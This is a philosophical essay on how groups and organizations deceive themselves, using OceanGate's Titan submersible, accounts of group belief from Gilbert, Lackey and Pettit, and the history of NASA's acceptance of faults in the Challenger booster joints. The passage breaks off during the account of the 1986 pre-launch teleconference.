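# Collective and Organizational Self-Deception

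## What it means to say that a group deceives itself

Collective self-deception is a false belief that a group keeps despite evidence it has, because a desire, fear or interest skews how the group handles that evidence. People apply the term to companies that overlook faults in their products, governments that misjudge an enemy and societies that avoid an unpleasant fact. Philosophers have written a great deal about self-deception in individuals but rather little about it in groups, so most of the vocabulary comes from work on individuals.

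The American company OceanGate is a recent example. Its submersible Titan carried paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, 3,840 meters down, in a hull whose middle section was a carbon-fiber cylinder. On July 15, 2022, as the Titan rose from dive 80, people on board and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. Sensors on the hull recorded a burst of noise and a jump in strain. The chief executive looked at the data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens," according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). GeekWire reported that OceanGate's team decided the bang was not a serious problem. On the next three dives, the hull responded differently to pressure near the surface, a sign that layers of the cylinder had separated. OceanGate had those readings on file and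 kept the hull in service. The Titan imploded on June 18, 2023, killing all five people aboard, including the chief executive, who was piloting it.

### Self-deception in one person

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) treats it as common ground that, at a minimum, some motive or emotion leads a self-deceived person to gain or keep a false belief despite contrary evidence. Nearly everything beyond that, it adds, is disputed. The definition has four parts: the person has the evidence, has a motive, handles the evidence in a skewed way because of the motive, and ends up with a false belief.

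In *Self-Deception*, Van Leeuwen (2013) gives the example of a woman who deceives herself about her failing business. She has seen the balance sheets and heard the customers complain, and she can understand both. But she wants the business to succeed and would be ashamed if it failed, so she dwells on one good day of sales and takes out a loan against profits that will not come.

The philosopher Alfred Mele holds that a person is self-deceived in coming to believe a statement *p* if four conditions are met. The statement is false. The person has a motive that leads them to treat evidence about *p* in a biased way. This bias produces the belief in the ordinary way, not through a freak chain of events. The evidence the person has at the time supports not-*p* better than it supports *p*. In response to critics, Mele later added the conditions that the person consciously thinks there is a significant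 chance that *p* is false and wrongly regards their own reasoning as properly directed.

That list leaves out intention, and philosophers dispute whether it should. An older view models self-deception on deceiving someone else, so the self-deceiver knows the truth and sets out to believe otherwise. This raises two puzzles, because such a person would have to believe *p* and not-*p* at once, and would have to fall for a trick while knowingly playing it. Defenders of intention answer by dividing the process between parts of the mind or over time. For example, an official might destroy the records of her wrongdoing and plant false ones, counting on her poor memory, and a year later sincerely believe the false records. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, observes that most authors now drop the requirement of intention and hold that a wish or an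 anxiety can cause self-deception without any plan to deceive. Critics object that this makes self-deception hard to tell from wishful thinking, and that it cannot explain why strong desires bias us on some subjects but not others. This weaker account is more useful for groups because it does not require anyone to have plotted to fool the organization.

### Error, ignorance, lying and gambling

Each of these can lead a group to act just as a self-deceived group would. They can be hard to tell apart, as in the Titan case, where each one fits some part of the record.

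An honest error is a misreading of the evidence that no motive explains. NTSB investigators come close to describing OceanGate's misreading of its hull data this way. The company plotted the strain on the hull against the time of day. The standard method is to plot strain against depth, because depth determines the load on the hull, and that plot clearly shows the change after dive 80. The investigators concluded that OceanGate's analysis was flawed and that the company was therefore unaware of the damage. Choosing the wrong axis is a mistake, but it does not by itself show that the engineers deceived themselves.

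A simpler case is a group that lacks information. OceanGate built the Titan's final cylinder from five layers bonded together, never made a scale model by that method, and never tested such a hull to the breaking point. It had no data on how a hull of this kind weakens, so a false belief about this did not contradict any evidence in its files. A related case is what Van Leeuwen calls willful ignorance, in which a person protects a comforting belief by avoiding places where contrary evidence might turn up. Skipping a test because it is expensive looks the same from outside as skipping it for fear of the result.

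Unlike a self-deceiver, a liar does not believe the falsehood. Wehofsits defines deceiving others as intentionally getting them to believe something that one thinks is false, or is at least not convinced of. After the bang, staff and passengers heard that the hull had merely shifted in its metal cradle. The person who offered this explanation was lying if he did not believe it, and self-deceived if he believed it because he wanted to go on diving. He would have used the same words in either case. Wehofsits also argues that lying and self-deception can reinforce each other.

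A knowing gamble involves no false belief either. The gambler judges the danger roughly correctly and accepts it for the sake of the prize. Someone who says "Let's dive again and see what happens" could easily be taking a risk he understands.

Self-deception seems to fit OceanGate best, though there was probably plain bad engineering too. The chief executive's presence on the last dive is strong evidence that he did not know the hull was about to fail, though it does not rule out a gamble. Honest error explains why the company missed the change in the strain curves. It explains the response to the bang much less well, because the burst of noise and the jump in strain were visible on OceanGate's own plots. The company still did not inspect the hull thoroughly, which would have meant taking it apart and would have taken time and money. In June 2026, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's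 *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* described a wider pattern that is much closer to self-deception, in which staff held assumptions about the hull and the adequacy of its testing and tended to disregard information that contradicted them.

### Two meanings of "the group deceived itself"

On the summative reading, "the group deceives itself" means that most of its members deceive themselves, much as "students think tuition is too high" means that most students think so. Each of these members has access to the evidence, but their own wishes or fears skew how they handle it. Members may also reinforce one another's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman with cancer who believes against the evidence that her outlook is good, and a friend who shares her fears and comes to the same belief, so that each reassures the other. But a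 member who never had the contrary evidence, and believes something false only because colleagues said so, is misinformed rather than self-deceived.

On the non-summative reading, to say that a group deceives itself is to say something about the group as a body. A corporate board may commit itself to the chief executive's forecast, and plan and borrow accordingly, while several directors privately think the forecast is nonsense. One can then say that the board believes the forecast even if few of its members do. If shared aims led the board to adopt the forecast against evidence the company had, the board deceived itself in this sense. Philosophers disagree about whether groups really have such beliefs, and the answer matters a good deal for questions of blame.

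The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same facts. In *Organisational self-deception*, a master's thesis in philosophy, Zsámboki (2024) imagines a communications department that puts only good results in its reports and press releases. Someone then uses those documents to write the company's annual performance review, and the company ends up with too rosy a view of itself. If the executives read only the review, they are honestly mistaken. But the company had the bad results, and a preference for good news kept them from reaching the executives.

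### Four questions to ask of a case

Since the outward behavior is so similar, the details have to decide. Four questions bring out most of what matters:

1. What evidence did the group hold, and where in it?
2. What did the group or its leaders gain from the false belief?
3. Was unwelcome evidence treated more harshly than welcome evidence?
4. What did the members themselves believe?

It matters where the evidence was, because "the company knew" can mean anything from a report on the chief executive's desk to a file that nobody had opened. At OceanGate, the strain and noise data from dive 80 reached the top of the company. The data showing a change in how the hull responded afterwards were also in the company's files, but a better plot was needed to make the change visible.

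A motive proves little by itself, because motives are easy to find. The Maritime Executive, a trade publication, puts the price of a place on the Titan at $125,000 to $250,000, so OceanGate had every reason to want a sound hull, but so does every other operator of submersibles. It also matters who would be harmed by a mistake, and how badly. Mele suggests that people demand more proof of a conclusion when wrongly accepting it would hurt them more. His defenders use the example of a man who loves a certain chocolate and hopes that no exploited farmers produced it. He needs a lot of convincing that they did. If he had a job promoting fair trade, where an error would ruin his reputation, he would look harder at the evidence, even though his wish was the same. By that reasoning, leaders are more exposed to self-deception when the harm from their errors would fall on others instead of themselves.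 The Titan is an awkward case for this idea, since the man who decided to keep diving risked his own life. However, people are swayed by the risks they perceive, and a pilot who is sure of his hull perceives very little risk.

The best way to tell a group's self-deception from honest error is to compare how it treated good and bad news. A careless analyst makes mistakes in both directions, while a motivated one makes them mostly in the direction he would like. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for this habit of judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants. Van Leeuwen describes someone who finds the evidence for man-made global warming not yet good enough, but who believes without any evidence that humans are not causing any. Either attitude alone might pass as caution or conviction, and the bias shows only when one compares the two standards of evidence.

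OceanGate's use of its scale models invites that comparison. Two one-third-size models failed at about 3,000 and 3,300 meters, well short of the Titanic's depth. The company and its contractor judged that the models' small diameter had made the wrinkles in the carbon fiber worse, and that the models did not represent the full-size hull. This may have been right as an engineering judgment. Yet OceanGate also used the sounds those models had made, together with sounds from an earlier cracked hull, to set the alarm meant to warn a pilot of danger. It relied on the models for a reason to keep diving after discounting their failures as evidence about the full-size hull.

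The last question, what members believed, is usually the hardest to answer, because people who testify after a disaster have reasons to remember selectively. It is also the only question whose answer lets us distinguish a lie or a gamble from a sincere mistake, and we need that answer to decide whether a case fits the summative reading. The testimony about OceanGate conflicts. The operations manager recalled that the chief executive preached safety a lot. A former director of marine operations said the company ignored his warnings. He had reported visible flaws in the Titan's first hull in January 2018, and OceanGate dismissed him that month. The Canadian investigators found that by 2023 few people with engineering or marine expertise remained. If so, most of the staff may sincerely have thought the hull was safe, partly because several people who doubted the company's methods had left.

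### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Nearly everything known about cases like this one comes from inquiries into disasters, and that distorts the evidence in two ways.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to see past warnings as clearer than they were. The bang of July 2022 was one incident among many at the time, though it now looks like an unmistakable signal. The Titan had lost parts of its outer casing, run out of battery power and spent a night on the surface with people inside. A year before the bang, on dive 63, the chief executive had heard a noise that he compared to the slap of a ruler on a table, and the hull went on to make twelve more trips to the depth of the Titanic. Two of those trips came after the bang, and they must have looked like proof that the hull was fine to anyone inclined to trust it. The NTSB investigators used a textbook method to plot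 the strain data against depth. OceanGate could have done the same in 2022, so the criticism of the company stands, but the investigators already knew that the hull had failed and therefore what to look for.

A belief should be judged by the evidence available when it was held. Mele's condition already does this, since it concerns the evidence a person has at the time. This matters especially for beliefs about risk. A company that called a one-in-a-thousand danger small was right even if an accident followed, and another company may run a terrible risk for years without an accident.

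Selection on the outcome is a different problem, and reading the documents more carefully does not fix it. Investigators study organizations where something has gone badly wrong. Suppose a hundred companies each ignore an alarming reading, and ninety-five of the readings meant nothing. The other five companies have disasters, and all five inquiries describe an ignored warning. Anyone who reads only the inquiries will conclude that ignoring a warning nearly always ends in catastrophe, when in this example it did so one time in twenty. The missing cases are hard to recover. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada lists earlier accidents and near misses on commercial submersibles, but cautions that the list may be incomplete because operators do not always report them.

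Disaster inquiries can show, often in great detail, how a group came to hold a false belief, but not how often the same habits do no harm or whether organizations that avoided disaster handled unwelcome evidence any better. Answering those questions requires records of groups that were right, or experiments in which the researcher decides who gets which facts before anyone knows the result.

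## Whether a group can be self-deceived when its members are not

The members of a self-deceived group might avoid self-deception in two ways. They might not share the group's false belief, like directors who privately think the chief executive's forecast is nonsense. Or they might share it innocently, because nobody showed them the evidence against it. Philosophers have mostly written about the first case, in which members privately reject the group's official view, but the second is probably more common in large organizations.

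One objection is that calling an organization self-deceived merely redescribes poor information flow. For example, one department may know of a fault while the department making the decision is never told. If nobody's wishes caused this failure, calling it "self-deception" explains nothing. The objection holds in many cases. Answering it requires showing that a desire, fear or interest explains why the information wasn't passed on. A good sign of this is that welcome news passed easily through the same channels.

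### Members who deceive themselves together

The British philosopher Anthony Quinton defended the summative account in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a statement about what a group thinks is a metaphor for the sum of what its members think. The account leaves open what makes a group's self-deception collective, since many people can deceive themselves in the same way without having anything to do with one another.

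Roy Dings proposed in 2017 that self-deception is social only when other people are a means by which each person deceives herself. The encyclopedia's example is someone who would like to think that climate change is not a serious problem. While she manages this alone, her self-deception is not social, even if everyone she knows agrees with her. Then she meets distressing evidence in an environmental science class and cannot dismiss it by herself. She seeks out like-minded people, who reassure her and keep further evidence away. Without them she would not be self-deceived. William Ruddick had earlier written of "joint self-deception," such as that of the woman with cancer and the friend who shares her hopes. Their self-deception meets Dings's condition if each helps to produce the other's belief.

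The condition is harder to apply to people who never chose the people around them. Someone who grew up among people who share her beliefs does not have to seek them out, and their presence alone shields her from contrary evidence. If that evidence never reaches her, she is misinformed rather than self-deceived.

Szanto (2017), in *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink*, describes closer cooperation, in which people deceive themselves while working on a shared task. He imagines a bank's risk management unit whose members want to maximize profit and so jointly play down speculative risks they have acknowledged. They may divide the labor, so that one analyst might pick a model that gives lower risk estimates while another leaves the worst year out of the data. Szanto thinks that such irrational beliefs become habits more easily than private ones, and that each member's sense of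 responsibility weakens.

He also describes how the influence can run in both directions, using a therapy group for heavy smokers that the psychologist Irving Janis studied. One man announced that he had stopped smoking. The others treated him as an outsider and agreed that smoking was an almost incurable addiction. He gave in and told them he was back to two packs a day, and they applauded. His relapse then reassured them that nobody could stop suddenly.

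Poor information flow does not explain these cases, since the risk officers had acknowledged the risks and the smokers were in the room with a person who was a counterexample to their belief. But the members themselves were biased, so the cases do not show that a group can be self-deceived when its members are not. Neither does the economist Roland Bénabou's model of contagious denial, which starts from individuals who would rather not know. Finding such a group requires an account on which a group's beliefs can differ from its members' beliefs.

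### Commitments and votes

In Margaret Gilbert's account, the best known of this kind, a group believes a statement when its members have each openly expressed a willingness to accept it together and all know this about one another. No member has to believe the statement privately.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose book *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) has shaped the recent debate, tests Gilbert's view with the example of a horse race. A group must name the likely winner before the race starts. Most members favor Cisco and rate Whiskey's chances as very poor, a minority thinks the reverse, and Jasper is everyone's second choice. With no time to argue, they all agree on Jasper. On Gilbert's account, the group now believes that Jasper will win, though with another hour the majority would have persuaded the others to choose Cisco. Lackey objects that a real belief should not depend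 on how much time the group has. *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, which retells the example, reasonably replies that individuals also reach different beliefs when they are rushed.

The group's verdict on the race came from a wish for agreement, and it goes against every member's reading of the evidence. This looks like self-deception, but nobody is fooled, and anyone in the group would admit that Jasper was a compromise.

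Christian List and Philip Pettit study group belief by examining the rules groups use to combine their members' judgments. Suppose a three-member board must decide whether a product is safe, and the product is safe only if conditions X and Y both hold.

| | Does X hold? | Does Y hold? | Is the product safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
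| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on X and Y separately and draws its conclusion from the results, it declares the product safe. If it votes directly on safety, it declares the product unsafe by two to one. Every member has reasoned correctly from their own views. On Pettit's account, the board believes the product is safe, because a majority accepts each of the conditions that everyone agrees safety depends on. A better voting rule would not remove the difficulty, because List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can turn every possible set of consistent individual views into a complete and consistent group view.

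The mismatch alone is not self-deception. Szanto notes that dilemmas of this kind are not in themselves irrational in his sense, and there can be good reasons for voting part by part. Suppose each member judges each condition correctly four times in five, and all these judgments are independent. The part-by-part vote then passes a safe product about 80 percent of the time, and the direct vote about 70 percent. When exactly one condition fails, the part-by-part vote wrongly passes the product about 9 percent of the time, and the direct vote about 7 percent. An honest board might prefer either rule, depending on which mistake it thinks is worse.

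So self-deception must also involve a motive. Assume that condition Y fails and that the board's evidence, taken together, indicated this. If the company's bylaws have always required part-by-part votes, the board has made an honest error. If the chair worked out beforehand how the members would vote and proposed the part-by-part vote because she wanted to launch the product, she had a motive, but she knew what she was doing. If the others did not notice, she manipulated them. If they noticed, went along with it and then told customers that the product was safe, they came close to lying.

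A better candidate for self-deception is a board with no fixed voting rule and a habit it has never examined. When it decides whether to launch a product, it votes separately on each condition for launching. When it considers a recall, which it thinks justified only if a defect is real and the company caused it, it votes directly on the recall. A conclusion that needs two conditions is always easier to pass when members vote on each condition separately, so the board applies a weaker test to the conclusions it likes. The members find the procedure sensible each time. Their interest in sales has skewed how the board handles evidence, and the board acts on a false conclusion although two of its three members still think the product is unsafe.

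Poor information flow does not explain this case, because every member can have heard every fact and opinion. The members are biased about procedure, though most of them are right about the product. It remains doubtful whether the board really believes what it has voted for.

### Lackey's objection from lies

Lackey thinks that Gilbert and Pettit both make it too easy for a group to believe something. Her main example is an imagined version of the tobacco company Philip Morris. All the directors accept the scientific evidence that smoking is addictive and causes disease. Because so much money is at stake, they jointly agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and the company says so in its advertising. The company is surely lying, which requires saying something it believes to be false. But on Gilbert's account the directors have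 just given the company the belief that smoking is harmless, so its advertisements would be sincere.

Her case against Pettit has the same structure as the safety vote. Three directors agree that smoking is safe only if it does not cause lung cancer, emphysema or heart disease. Each director thinks it causes one of these diseases, and each names a different one. All three therefore conclude that smoking is unsafe. But for each disease, two of the three think smoking does not cause it, so on Pettit's account the company believes that smoking is safe.

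*Believing is said of groups in many ways* questions whether this is always the wrong result. The group could be a public health committee instead of a tobacco board, with members who rule out a risk only if they are more than 95 percent sure that it is absent. Misleading evidence might leave each member 99 percent sure that smoking does not cause two of the three diseases and 93 percent sure about the third, which differs from member to member. No member can then be more than 93 percent sure that smoking is safe, so none of them believes it. But the committee's average confidence is 97 percent on each disease, and its confidence that smoking causes none of them might still exceed 95 percent, in which case it could call smoking safe without lying. If it treated the three risks as independent, however, that confidence would drop to about 91 percent, and Pettit's rule would credit it with a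 belief that it should not have. A yes-or-no vote does not record how sure people are, so a group that relies on one can become too confident without any motive to be.

In the 2000s, before Lackey's book, K. Brad Wray, A. W. M. Meijers and Raul Hakli objected that Gilbert's account would let groups choose their beliefs. One response is that groups only accept propositions and never believe them, much as a lawyer accepts for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. If so, a group as such never meets the definition of self-deception, which requires a false belief. We could still blame a company for adopting a policy against its own evidence because the policy was profitable, but we would be accusing it of recklessness or dishonesty, and only individual people could be self-deceived.

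Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, accepts that Philip Morris is not lying in Lackey's story and explains our disapproval differently. On one reading of the story, the company itself possesses the scientific evidence. We expect any believer to fit its beliefs to its evidence, and the company fails to do so. On another reading, only the directors as individuals have the evidence, because they have jointly agreed, for financial reasons, that no reliable studies exist. The company therefore lacks evidence that it ought to have. Schwengerer compares this to a physicist who protects a pet theory by skipping every talk and article that might refute it. He argues that, on both readings, we disapprove because the company has made a blameworthy mistake in forming its beliefs.

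This defense makes it harder to tell lying from self-deception. A company that holds a false belief against evidence it has, because the belief is profitable, fits the definition of self-deception exactly. So directors who all know the truth could make their company self-deceived rather than dishonest by passing a resolution. This seems to me a strong reason not to rely on joint acceptance alone. Gilbert's defenders could perhaps reply that real acceptance has to guide what a company does when its own money is at risk. On this view, if Philip Morris advertised that smoking was harmless while quietly setting money aside for lawsuits from sick customers, it never accepted the claim. That test would be useful in practice, but it requires more than a joint declaration.

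Under Lackey's group agent account, a group believes a statement when a significant percentage of its operative members, those whose decisions determine what the group does, believe it and their reasons, taken together, do not seriously contradict one another. On this account, Philip Morris believes that smoking is harmful, so its advertisements are lies. Only one member of the three-member board believes that its product is safe, so the board presumably does not believe this, and Lackey would not count it as self-deceived.

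Lackey's account leaves room for a self-deceived group whose members innocently believe something false. Zsámboki builds on it to separate self-deception *in* organizations, which happens to individuals at work, from the self-deception *of* an organization. The executives in his example, who read only the rosy annual review, share a false belief for compatible reasons, so on her account the company believes it too. Whether the company has deceived itself depends on why the review left out the bad results. If the communications department had room for only ten results and picked them at random, the problem is poor information flow. If it left out the bad ones because its managers like good news, there is a motive, and the objection fails.

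### Whose beliefs count, and which evidence

Critics have attacked both of Lackey's conditions. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* describes a tobacco board of eleven, all of whom believe that smoking causes cancer. Six remember the research correctly and blame one chemical. The other five misremember it and blame another, and each camp denies that tobacco contains the chemical the other blames. The board then announces that smoking does not cause cancer. It is plainly lying, but on Lackey's account it has no belief to lie about, because the members' reasons contradict one another.

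Simion (2022), in *Review of ‘The Epistemology of Groups’, Jennifer Lackey*, doubts that a group's beliefs should depend so heavily on its operative members. She is criticizing Lackey's account of *justified* group belief, which relies on them in the same way. In the imaginary country of Darmania, almost everyone believes in witches, without any evidence. Only the king and his government of three know that there are none. It seems right to say that Darmanians believe in witches, though the operative members do not. In the reverse case, where only the rulers believe in witches, it seems right to say that Darmanians know there are none. One could reply that "Darmanians" names the population and not the government, and that each is a group with its own beliefs. I find that answer convincing. It matters after a disaster, when the claim that "the company thought it was safe" may be true of the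 board but not of the workforce.

Simion also disagrees with Lackey about which evidence a group has. Suppose a jury hears reliable hearsay that the defendant fled the scene with blood on his clothes, but the judge rules it inadmissible, and the remaining evidence favors innocence. Lackey holds that the jury may be legally justified in believing the defendant innocent, but that the hearsay still counts against the belief. Simion replies that rules about evidence are part of what makes twelve people a jury, so the jury has a good reason to ignore the hearsay even though the same people, considered apart from that role, do not. If she is right, an organization can sometimes set information aside without deceiving itself. An engineering review, for example, is not biased merely because it excludes anecdotes, but it is biased if it makes an exception for anecdotes about successes.

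Evidence can also be divided among a group's members so that no one person has all of it. Simion describes a study by Edwin Hutchins of a ship coming into port. Each crew member tracks one landmark, and a system combines the readings into a position and course. The crew knows that the ship is heading north at 12 miles per hour, though no single sailor does. Simion accepts that a group can know something in this way as long as its members could access the information. American courts have sometimes reasoned similarly about companies.

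The objection about information flow is strongest here. On the ship, a working system combines the readings. But if each of five engineers knows one harmless-looking fact and nobody has ever combined them, the company has the evidence only in the sense that someone could assemble it. Its failure to do so shows self-deception only if something besides the cost or difficulty of the job prevented it, such as a manager's fear of what the combined facts would show.

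### The organization as a divided mind

Hyska's *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (2023) points out that, on Lackey's account, a group can also unknowingly say something it does not believe. Suppose a reporter asks a drug company's spokesperson whether its opioid pill is still safe if someone crushes the coating. She does not know and has no time to ask, so she says yes, guessing that the company thinks so. But most of the board members know from confidential tests that crushing the pill increases the risk of overdose, so the company does not believe what she has said on its behalf.

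The directors might also be in a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold a view and wrongly think that most others do not. In this case, each director has seen the tests but assumes that the others have not and that they think the pill is safe. On Lackey's account, the board believes that the pill is dangerous, but it may also wrongly believe that it believes the pill is safe.

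One can also take this case as an objection to Lackey's account. If every director hides the same belief, that belief never comes up in discussion and explains none of the board's decisions, so it is odd to call it the board's belief. If the directors have openly agreed to treat the pill as safe, Gilbert's account gives the more natural answer, that the board believes the pill is safe. But her account handles the case of the tobacco company worse than Lackey's does.

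Hyska shows how a group might lie to itself. Lying requires an intention to deceive, and the company's directors have none, since they do not yet know what the spokesperson said. This would be true even if one scheming executive had kept the spokesperson uninformed so that nobody could accuse the company of lying. Lackey does not want companies to avoid the charge of lying this way. Hyska argues that Lackey would therefore have to accept that a group can intend something that few or none of its members intend. But then a group's beliefs would belong to its operative members, its statements may come from spokespeople, and its intentions may be found somewhere else. One part could deceive another, as in the psychoanalytic theories that divide a person into conscious and unconscious parts.

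Hyska claims only that a group can successfully lie to itself, at least about what it believes. This does not establish that a group can give itself a false belief about pills. Her original case also involves only poor information flow. The scheming executive adds a motive, but it is the executive's own, and the simplest description is that one person deceived the public by keeping colleagues uninformed.

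In 2000, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers used the same picture of a divided mind to explain NASA's false belief that damage to the O-ring seals on the space shuttle's boosters posed little risk, an error that led to the loss of Challenger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Trivers argued that NASA as a whole had strong incentives to represent the risk as small, and that its safety unit mishandled data suggesting otherwise. He suggested that the people running NASA were its "conscious part," and that the troubling information ended up in parts of the organization inaccessible to them.

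Trivers holds that individuals evolved to deceive themselves because sincere people show fewer signs of lying and so deceive others more successfully. By analogy, organizations would have a similar reason to keep bad news from senior managers. Managers who have never heard about a fault can sincerely reassure customers and politicians. Hyska's spokesperson, who believed what she said, was useful to her company in this way.

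The comparison has an obvious weakness, however. Szanto objects to theories that split an irrational person into several rational agents, because they lose the conflict within one mind that made the person irrational. Two people who hold incompatible beliefs merely disagree, and the parts of an organization really are separate people. The engineers who worry about a seal are fully conscious, and managers who have not heard from them are ignorant in the ordinary way. So the comparison by itself does not answer the charge about information flow. Trivers can answer it only because, in his account, decision-makers at NASA were also biased and discounted both the evidence and the people who took it seriously. That means some of the motive belongs to individual managers.

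*Institutional self-deception*, a philosophy thesis from Rhodes University in South Africa, argues that an institution can be self-deceived even if nobody in it is. It rejects existing explanations of group self-deception, which it says come down to either a few key people or most of the members deceiving themselves. It distinguishes institutional self-deception from an institution's lying to itself, which also does not depend on any individual doing so. The way to prevent either would be to change the institution's structure and procedures.

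A skeptic will notice that this would also cure poor information flow. The thesis requires a motive that belongs to the institution and to nobody in particular, and the source of such a motive is not obvious. It may build up in the rules. Suppose that a company forwards sales figures to its board the same day, while a defect report needs three signatures. Nobody designed this to hide defects. Managers added each signature after a false alarm had cost money, but added none after a sales forecast proved too optimistic. Each change was reasonable at the time. Over the years, though, the company's interest in sales has shaped how evidence reaches the board, and the directors sincerely believe that their products have few defects. If another company's mail system loses one report in ten regardless of content, its directors may be just as wrong about defects, but the problem there is poor information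 flow.

An interest that works only by affecting which rules survive may not be a motive at all. People who think that motives need a mind will say that the first company is only badly designed. Others identify a belief by what it does. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* gives the example of a university that pays women less and promotes them less often, though few people in it think that women's work is worth less. One might still credit the university with that belief, because its rules and practices produce the behavior that the belief would explain. By the same reasoning, a company that treats every defect report as a probable false alarm believes that defect reports are probably false alarms. I lean toward calling this self-deception, because the error is one-sided, favors the company's interest and will recur with the next product. But the case is weaker than that of Szanto's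 bankers, and apart from Anna Elisabetta Galeotti's study of politics, philosophers have given few detailed accounts of how a group as such deceives itself.

The essay concludes that no single account of group belief serves every purpose, and it uses punishment to explain why. Suppose a company has publicly denied a danger. If most of its directors knew better, a fine makes sense, because it costs the shareholders money and they will put pressure on the board. If the knowledge existed only as the output of the company's committees and reporting rules, ordering the company to change those rules makes more sense. Remedies for self-deception differ in a similar way. Replacing biased directors may help a board like the one that used a lenient vote for launches and a strict one for recalls. It would do little for the company with the three signatures, because the new directors would receive the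 same reports as the old ones.

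## How NASA came to accept known faults in the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for years that the joint did not work as designed, and they had written down most of what they knew. Readers can therefore follow NASA's belief about the joint almost flight by flight, which is rarely possible in other cases. Robert Trivers based his picture of NASA as a divided mind on the same history.

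### A seal that opened when it should have closed

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Where two segments met, a lip on one fitted into a slot on the other, and two rubber rings called O-rings closed the gap. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. At ignition, pressure would push the first ring into the gap to seal it, and the second ring was a backup.

In a 1977 test of the joint, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. They expected the metal surfaces to press together on the rings, but they bent apart by up to 52 thousandths of an inch, according to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause serious trouble. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, an engineer named Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged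 was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979, but the Commission found no reply to them.

In 1980, NASA coded the joint between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets 1R on its list of critical parts, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. The backup was a second O-ring, and according to the same entry, nobody knew whether it would seal once pressure passed 40 percent of its maximum. After more tests, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center changed the code to 1 in December 1982 because it no longer counted the second ring as a backup. Program rules required one, so NASA headquarters waived the rule the following March, a week before the next launch.

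This changed people's minds less than one might expect. Marshall's managers still thought the second ring would work unless the parts fit together unusually badly. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still used the old code long afterward.

### How erosion became acceptable

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them to a depth of 53 thousandths of an inch. Marshall did not report this at the top-level review before the next flight.

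Erosion became a formal issue after a flight in February 1984 damaged O-rings in two joints. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch from a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 95 thousandths missing had still sealed. Based on this margin of about 5 percent, NASA recorded the damage as no obstacle to future launches.

Some of the damage came from a safety check in which technicians blew air between the rings of an assembled joint to see whether they held. At low pressure, the putty could hold the air back and hide a bad ring, so NASA and Thiokol raised the pressure. But the higher pressure left holes in the putty, and the holes focused hot gas on the ring. As the pressure went up, the share of flights with damage in the rocket's nozzle joint rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 percent. Managers knew about this side effect but accepted it because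 they wanted to be sure that every joint passed the check, which was a defensible choice. The side effect also gave them an explanation for the erosion, and people worry less about damage they can explain.

Two flights in 1985 should have weakened that confidence. In January, a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far, and soot got past the first ring in two of the joints between booster segments. Thiokol concluded that cold had made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight, but called the condition acceptable. In April, the first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. It eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the second ring eroded too.

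Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, responded with a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that a weak leak check had missed a bad ring and that the stronger check would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the erosion calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the other joints, and he answered by explaining the leak check again.

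The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, objected to NASA's claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three." Officials based the claim on a test in which a ring failed only when cut three times as deep as the erosion they had found. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman compared the eroded ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Such a beam has no safety factor, because it should not crack at all.

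By then, some of the people who knew the joint best were frightened. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in July 1985 that the company could lose a flight and its crew. In August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good second seal was critical, but that it was safe to keep flying. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although a team was still trying to fix the joint. Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the internal request, told the Commission that he did it "because I was asked to do it."

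### The teleconference of January 27

The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Thiokol had measured the effect by compressing an O-ring between two plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F, the ring stayed in contact with them. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. In a booster, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second.

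That evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone that NASA wait until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, agreed in testimony to the Presidential Commission that he had said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he had also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Witnesses recalled Mulloy asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy said he might have used some of those words, but that he was objecting to a new temperature limit invented on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

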